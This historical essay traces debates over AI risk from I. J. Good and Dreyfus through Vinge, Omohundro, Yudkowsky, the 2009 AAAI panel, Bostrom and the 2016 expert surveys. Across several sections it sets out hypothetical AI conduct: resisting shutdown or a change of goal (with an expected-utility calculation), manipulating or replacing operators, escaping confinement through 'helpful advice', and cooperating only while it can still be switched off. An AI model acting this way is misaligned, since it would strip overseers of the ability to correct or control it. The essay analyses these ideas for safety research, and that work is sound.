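AI researchers ignored Good, though in the 1960s several of the most prominent did not think his machine impossible. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines would, in a "visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

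Muehlhauser's 2016 study is the most careful check on how typical such forecasts were. He did it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was examining risks from advanced AI and wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced many published predictions to their original sources, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers exaggerate it. Simon's much-quoted line of 1960, that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of job. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Turing's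 first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

The field also had skeptics. Muehlhauser points to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1963 considered what to do if machines got smarter than people and started to take over. Shannon thought people would not face this problem for a long time, if they ever did, because existing machines were so unintelligent and it was so hard to program anything general. That was a good reason at the time to postpone the question, but not for people who expected human-level machines within a generation.

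Arthur Samuel offered them a different reassurance. He told Burck in 1964 that programs would one day instruct machines to design more powerful machines, which concedes much of Good's third step. But he thought people would always stay on top, because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence than the machine will have. If that were a general law, no designer could produce anything more intelligent than itself, and the intelligence explosion could not start. Evolution is a counterexample, since it produced people without understanding anything.

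Samuel allowed one exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which might act independently of its makers. He rated the chance of building a reasonable copy about as high as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But he also reported that the brain has about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of the estimate. Samuel's better argument was that nobody knew how the cells were connected, which no amount of money could have fixed in 1964.

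None of this explains why researchers who rejected Samuel's law also wrote so little about control. Perhaps they assumed that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people wanted. Most early AI papers contained no forecasts, so there is little record of what researchers privately expected.

### Dreyfus and the case that AI had stalled

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the field's announcements with its results and found a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. In chess, for example, a Los Alamos program played legal games on a reduced board in 1956 and beat a weak player. Two years later Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw described a more elaborate program, and Simon declared that only "moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from his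 ten-year forecasts. In October 1960 their program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. By 1965, two years before Simon's deadline for a computer to become world champion, Dreyfus could find no program that played even amateur chess.

Machine translation had followed the same pattern. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries and concluded that a working system was close. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting one. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the easy ones.

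Dreyfus thought these failures had a common source. He argued that people can notice things at the edge of attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and that nobody could reduce these abilities to the explicit rules a digital computer follows. He thought further progress in the areas that depended on them would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the brain.

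Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed Dreyfus, but changed his mind after reading him. He judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, although Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules counted heavily against the dates Good predicted for the first ultraintelligent machine, but it did not rule out the kind of machine Good had in mind, because he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

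Dreyfus also caught Wiener repeating the field's publicity. In 1959 Wiener had told philosophers in New York that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Dreyfus traced Wiener's optimism to a report that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, which was not yet fully debugged, was "good in the opening". Those who warned about powerful machines had relied on the same claims as their promoters, so the warnings lost some of their support when the claims failed.

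### Funding cuts and the end of the forecasts

Official reviewers soon reached conclusions like Dreyfus's. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. After Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks have severe limits, funding for that work fell to almost nothing. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending at about the same time. Many histories date the first "AI winter" from 1973.

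Lack of money cannot be the main reason talk of human-level AI faded, however, because such talk stayed rare after the money returned. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser cites, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow task. One such system configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet in a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

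He warns against relying too heavily on the collection. The people who assembled it were working with an institute concerned about AI risk and may have searched mainly in familiar places, and he found forecasts they had missed. Still, according to all the histories he read, by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was and had learned to guard against bold predictions. Drew McDermott, an AI scientist, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability and therefore "on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he opened a panel discussion at which senior researchers urged their colleagues to restrain expectations, and the term "AI winter" comes from that discussion. A young researcher who took up Good's scenario then would have been going against that advice. The study of bacterial variation had become disreputable in much the same way before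 Lederberg took it up.

The caution about dates was sensible. Simon's failure to produce a chess champion by 1967 was good evidence that human-level AI was not close. It was much weaker evidence that such AI would never come, and no evidence that it would be safe when it did. Researchers had not given up on it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. More than half therefore expected them within about 50 years, but few of them seem to have thought that anyone needed to do anything about it.

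In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he now expected in about 1994, give or take ten years. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why switching the machine off might not work. It could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well and choose older men with little fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed or even imprisoned. He wrote that people should therefore watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. The proposal attracted little interest. Lukeprog's admittedly incomplete timeline has only five entries after Good's 1970 paper, the last from 1993. One is a novel and another is by Good himself.

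### Vinge's restatement

The last entry is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based his prediction mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the prediction failed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

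Vinge stated a premise that Good had left out when he saw "no reason" why progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supported it with an analogy to evolution. People solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and he argued that faster minds would widen the gap again. The analogy makes the premise easier to imagine, but it doesn't settle whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

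Vinge's more original contribution was on control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their output before using it. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given years of his own time, could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. He also argued that building rules into the machine would not help much, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous versions. The prison example shows how a machine could escape, but it assumes that the machine would try, because the prisoner already wants to leave.

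Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, the only work by Good that Vinge could cite properly, but Good had written about extermination in 1959 and about the off-switch in 1970. Vinge also remembered another of Good's ideas from the 1960s, could not find where it had appeared, and asked readers for help. No journal or textbook collected ideas about the danger, so newcomers had to work out again what others had already written. Vinge did cite Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book predicting the end of progress had named the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would upset his forecast.

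### Could AI safety have begun in the 1960s?

Good's argument easily meets much of Zuckerman and Lederberg's test for a postmature discovery. Researchers in the 1960s could have understood it, because he wrote in plain English and it needs no mathematics beyond a geometric series. Good saw its implications, and the optimists should have seen them easily too, given their own forecasts.

Whether anyone had the methods is harder to say, because that depends on what such a field would have worked on. Besides experiments on checkers programs with faulty scores, there was theoretical work within reach. Take the off-switch. Suppose a machine expects to score S if it keeps running and nothing if its operators switch it off, which they will do with probability p. Disabling the switch costs it c points. A machine that maximises its expected score will disable the switch whenever

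p × S > c.

With S = 100, p = 0.1 and c = 5, it gains 10 points on average and gives up 5. The calculation doesn't depend on a will to live or on resentment, and almost any other goal would give the same result. Researchers now call this argument instrumental convergence: very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The argument would have given the machine in Good's story about the operators a reason to stay switched on, which the story lacked, and it would have answered Samuel's point that machines have no will. It uses expected utility theory, which was well known by the 1950s. A few people could also have studied the missing premise in Good's argument, which was how long computer design cycles took and how much of the work machines were doing.

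Practical methods for controlling an advanced machine, however, fit Wyatt's technical kind of prematurity well. Shannon noted in 1963 that the largest simulated neural networks had a few thousand cells, compared with his figure of about ten billion for the brain. Anyone who wanted to experiment with control methods would probably have used programs with hand-written rules, and the lessons might not have applied to large networks that learn.

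So a small theoretical field could have started in the 1960s, and by Zuckerman and Lederberg's standard it probably started late. An experimental field would have had little to work on. The theorists would have cost a few salaries, but keeping them employed after 1973 would have been difficult because their subject depended on a forecast that most of their colleagues had recently come to find embarrassing.

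## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, called together a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Earlier replies to the warnings had come from individuals such as Arthur Samuel. Few people were better placed than the panel's members to judge what AI could do, and they spent months on the subject. They could also consider more developed arguments than Good's, because Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky had each just published one.

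### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper came out in February 2008, and he presented it at a conference in Memphis the next month. The transcript of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is the plainest account of his reasoning.

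He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and asked the audience to imagine a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm will help it in every later game. But a careless change might alter its goal, so it also has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goal is before changing anything.

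The robot should also make its preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar each time to move somewhere it likes better. After three moves it is back where it started and three dollars poorer. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics, according to which an agent that nobody can exploit like this must act as if it were maximising its expected utility:

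EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome) × (utility of the outcome).

Utility here is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for its own inconsistencies, including those no competitor had yet exploited, and so to come close to this ideal.

The more worrying drives follow from the formula. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess, and its owner wants to change its goal to checkers. The robot judges the change by its present goal, which gives checkers no value. Accepting is worth 0 and refusing is worth 1,000, so it will refuse if it can, even though it would be content with checkers afterwards. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues gave a human parallel in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to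 kill people, he would turn it down, because he does not want people killed.

A chess-playing robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to stay on. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others in the process. Almost any other goal would have the same results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later reworked these drives into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

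Omohundro allowed for exceptions, though he thought they were unusual. For example, a machine might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, or give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He also doubted that forbidding a machine to modify itself would work, since it could build a second machine to run the modified code.

### Where the argument is open to attack

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, contains the most natural objection. A chess program searches through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power will make it search further, but it will never consider guarding its plug, because chess positions don't include one.

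This is true of ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro invited the objection by telling his audience that "even chess robots" could be harmful. His argument applies only to a machine that can predict how its actions in the physical world will affect its goal. He stated this condition, but in 2008 no machine came close to meeting it in general.

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputed the assumption about design, arguing that the frightening scenarios apply to machines that reason with logical propositions and maximise an explicit utility function. Nobody had built a general intelligence that way. The only working general intelligences were humans, whose behaviour, in his view, comes from many interacting weak constraints. He thought a machine built similarly would take context into account rather than pursue one badly written goal to the end.

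Loosemore did not discuss the theorem that Omohundro relied on, but his objection is consistent with it. The theorem describes an agent that nobody can exploit and does not show that engineers will build one. However, Loosemore's own example partly supports Omohundro, because most people avoid death and want more money than they have, even though they are far from perfect maximisers. The drives therefore seem to appear in agents of other designs too, though perhaps in a milder form.

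Each step of Omohundro's argument is short, and the economics was decades old, but he had no machine to which the argument applied. Some people objected for other reasons. He had expected them to ask how to design safe systems. Instead, Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, some audience members were "red in the face" and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his argument held only for evolved creatures.

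### Yudkowsky on misplaced confidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

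He thought the greatest danger was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. One cause is anthropomorphism, which he illustrated with an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they believed God can be in many places at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place at a time. Other subjects read the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole earth. They also pictured it in strongly human terms, though less so than the first group pictured God. A person may therefore sincerely deny that an AI would be like a human and still predict its behaviour by imagining a human. That habit could lead people to fear resentful robots needlessly, but also to trust without good reason that a clever machine would be kind.

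Yudkowsky's best-known example was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their basic motivation. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the trained network also classed a tiny picture of a smiley face as a happy human. A weak machine could satisfy the network only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test, but a superintelligent one might satisfy it more easily by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

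Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. This confuses what a machine knows with what it is built to pursue, since the machine could know the difference and still aim at whatever the network scores highest. Loosemore gave a better answer, suggesting code that makes the machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that it might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve, and Loosemore asked why a machine that must check before acting would do the rewiring first. I think much depends on the check's design. A firm rule to ask before acting would block the rewiring, but a goal of obtaining approval would encourage it.

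Yudkowsky also explained how slow progress could turn into an intelligence explosion. Suppose each improvement a machine makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is less than 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.9994, the total is about 1,667. With k = 1.0006, the total has no limit, although k is only about a tenth of one percent higher. He took these numbers from the physics of the first nuclear reactor. The example shows that steady research need not produce steady results. But nobody had measured k for AI, so a sceptic could fairly doubt that it would ever reach 1.

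He rejected the view that nobody need worry until AI exists, because people could not count on a long warning. He and his colleagues were more cautious in the 2010 paper's section "Is Concern Premature?". They could not be confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, and they accepted that reducing the risk would get easier as such AI came closer. They therefore recommended starting with work whose benefits would build up over time, such as theories of how a machine could rewrite itself and keep its goals. This directly answered the charge that the work was premature in the everyday sense, although they had no evidence of how much such theories would help.

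### Who was on the panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included the leading machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a car that drove itself across a desert in 2005. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent public sceptics about AI risk, were also members. The list does not include Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Vinge or Good.

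Under its terms of reference, which cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, the panel was to respond to concerns that people could lose control of intelligent machines. Its members divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe chaired the group on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired the group on ethics and law.

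After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same social responsibility and produce an equally crisp report that the public could read. They also thought Asilomar "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

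### What the panel concluded

Six panel members presented highlights at a large AI conference on 15 July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the conclusions in August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. On the main question, they reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was equally sceptical of a "coming singularity" and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

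The group on pace and control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach the public about the benefits of AI and to turn attention to nearer-term problems that researchers could act on.

The panel supported some research on control. Members agreed that it would be valuable to have better methods for understanding and verifying the range of a complex system's behavior, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and describe the forms it might take. They expected this work to clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

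The panel's near-term advice was more detailed. It recommended research on protecting privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and how people might respond to machines that appear to have feelings. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malware that learns about its victims. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but the panel wanted defensive research to begin before there was evidence of any.

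### Reasons given and missing

Horvitz and Selman's interim report is a summary only a few pages long, so it can't fairly be expected to defend every conclusion in full. They came closest to explaining the scepticism when they described the pace of the field. In 1975 the biologists had just learned to modify genes and had recently paused some of their experiments. AI had instead made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which its researchers often found disappointingly slow.

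That was good evidence that nothing drastic was about to happen, but the panel's subject was the long term. Horvitz and Selman gave no dates or probabilities, even though one group's original topic was the timing of disruptive advances. By August they were calling it the group on "shorter-term challenges". A reader cannot tell whether the panel thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely within twenty years or unlikely ever, or whether "low" meant one chance in twenty or one in a million. These possibilities would justify very different amounts of precaution.

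It is also unclear which part of the argument the members rejected. They might have doubted that people would ever build human-level machines, that such machines could improve themselves quickly, or that they would be hard to control. Horvitz and Selman wrote that members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the only authors they named were the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov. They attributed the public's fears largely to novels and films, and did not discuss Omohundro's explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off.

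Two of the recommendations are also hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was too early to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The members were entitled to doubt a claim that nobody had connected to existing machines, but reassuring the public required evidence too. The advice on malware shows that the panel was willing to prepare for a danger that had not yet appeared. Malware that learns probably seemed very different to the members from an intelligence explosion because ordinary malware already existed, which made a version that learns easy to imagine.

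The message did not reach the public as the panel intended. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Replies in 2012

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, reprinted the report with two commentaries. The reprint, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), still described the final report as forthcoming.

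The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's conclusions reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and gave deep machine learning, which passes data through many layers of processing, as an example of a promising brain-inspired approach. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people could control it. He wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He did not estimate the odds either, but he was asking for open-mindedness, which requires less evidence than reassurance does.

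Vinge was surprisingly mild for someone who had predicted the end of the human era. He agreed with the panel that software and hardware for collaboration were important, and he thought that these, together with continued discussion, were the best way to secure a good outcome. He also wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

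Others took up the panel's request for a better definition. In his slides *What Could We Do About Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Dewey quoted the request and called for more concrete mechanisms and for models of which resources matter most. By 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had produced a formal model of the AI drives Omohundro described. The panel's members could have asked for such a model, or built one, in 2009.

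### Selman's recollection

About five years after the panel, Selman described its mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. He recalled that members thought AI developments deserved careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". This is one chair's brief recollection, but it suggests that the source and tone of the warnings counted against them, as well as their content.

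By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptions. Selman said even Thrun's car had driven around "blind" in 2005. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to these older methods.

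Much of the improvement came from deep neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He took it as support for Hans Moravec's view that progress in AI depends on hardware. Waltz, a member of the panel, had already based a forecast of human-level AI on trends in computing power. Selman also mentioned large sets of human-labelled data and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He still counted common sense among the unknowns.

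All these changes concern how soon capable machines might arrive, and none bears directly on whether such machines would resist control. They therefore mainly weakened the objection that the worry came too early to be useful.

Researchers who now took the prospect seriously still did not agree on what to do. Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 had faced immediate risks and could reduce them by physically containing their experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology, which also had ordinary uses such as driving cars, would be much harder. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Provable limits were close to the verification research that the panel had recommended in 2009. Horvitz set up a much longer inquiry than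 the panel's, which had lasted about a year. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the new project's roots to the panel's work.

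## The dispute over Superintelligence, 2014–2016

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which reached far more readers than Omohundro's conference paper or Yudkowsky's chapter. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, it became a *New York Times* bestseller, with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Journalists began asking AI researchers about the warning, so their reasons for rejecting it are much better recorded than the reasons researchers had for rejecting such warnings in earlier decades.

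### Bostrom's argument

Much of the book developed earlier ideas, including Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence could get so far ahead that nobody would be able to oppose it. The outcome would then depend on its final goals, the things it pursued for their own sake.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to run a factory, but the skill would not determine what the factory should make. In his best-known example, a superintelligence has the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

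Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to argue against the hope that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would see what is right and want to do it. Bostrom answered that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being rational in that sense.

The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have a bad goal. Bostrom needed two more claims to argue that. The first is instrumental convergence, which holds that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to resist shutdown and acquire resources. The second is that people will find it very hard to specify a goal they would be happy to see pursued to the limit. A critic could accept orthogonality and still reject the second claim, for example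 by arguing that a machine trained on human behaviour would pick up roughly human goals.

Bostrom also doubted that testing would reveal the problem. A weak machine with a bad goal has a reason to cooperate while its makers can still switch it off, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later. He concluded that people must learn to control a superintelligence before they build one. He did not say that they would build one soon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote him as writing that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near.

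### Mars, the Roomba and the Stanford panel

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview from early 2015, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it now would not be productive. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The best English-to-Chinese translation systems, he said, had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

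That was good evidence that machines learned inefficiently, but it didn't show how far an inefficient learner could get with still more data. Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016, Ng conceded that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. A year later he told Stanford GSB (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious issue, the loss of jobs.

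Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought the comparison was false. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a passage in which he instead compared AI research to a plan to move there "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat". This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is remote, but a weaker one to Ng's other point, that he did not know how to work on it productively. Engineers know what an air supply has to do, but in 2015 nobody could say nearly as much about the controls a superintelligence would need.

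In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need both an intention to do something and a deep understanding of people, and that deep learning supplied neither. He suggested that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, might have more intention than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around furniture and circles over dirty patches, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. Brooks thought malevolent AI was probably centuries away and called worrying about it "an immense waste of time".

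Bostrom's argument applies even to a machine that bears nobody ill will, such as the paperclip machine, but the machine must understand the world well enough to outmanoeuvre people. Brooks was right that nothing in 2014 came close to that.

His timeline is harder to defend. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they wrote. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which would make his own figure of "centuries" a guess too. He also thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. He meant this to be reassuring, but I. J. Good had argued that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard.

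In September 2016 Horvitz's project issued its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016). The seventeen-member panel included Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to a repost, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent were unlikely "in the near future".

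The panel was more careful than Ng or Brooks because it limited its reassurance to the near future. It was responding to what it called the more fantastic predictions in the popular press. Bostrom could have agreed with both statements without changing his argument.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni wanted data on what experts believed. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the survey's only question. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which explicitly includes scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 percent.

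| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* with a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know think AI threatens humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the last two rows and got 92.5 percent. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe added every row except "never" and got 75 percent. They said Etzioni could just as easily have written a headline saying that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable".

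Both majorities include the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years". Russell was one of them, and he was annoyed that his answer was used as evidence that he saw no threat. Etzioni took a distant date as a reason not to worry. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Etzioni did not ask the fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous, so neither total shows how many thought it would be. For evidence on that question, Dafoe and Russell turned to the survey he had criticised Bostrom for using. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that survey, which went to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely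 bad for humanity.

But "inevitable" was also an exaggeration. A fellow could expect superintelligence without thinking it certain, or expect it and think it harmless. One comment BioEdge reprinted was "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Going by Dafoe and Russell's headline, that person would have been on their side.

Another fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would tell on the rest.

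### The survey of machine learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported a larger survey that asked about both timing and danger. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded between May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing disproportionately many replies from people with strong views. Respondents had somewhat shorter careers and fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents.

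Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents' combined forecast was a 10 percent chance of this within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of reaching this level to be 10, 50 and 90 percent. Their median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years. It asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 1, 10 and 30 percent. The estimated chance within 40 years was therefore 50 percent with the first wording and 30 percent with the second. When a third version asked about automating every occupation, the combined forecast gave a 50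 percent chance within 122 years.

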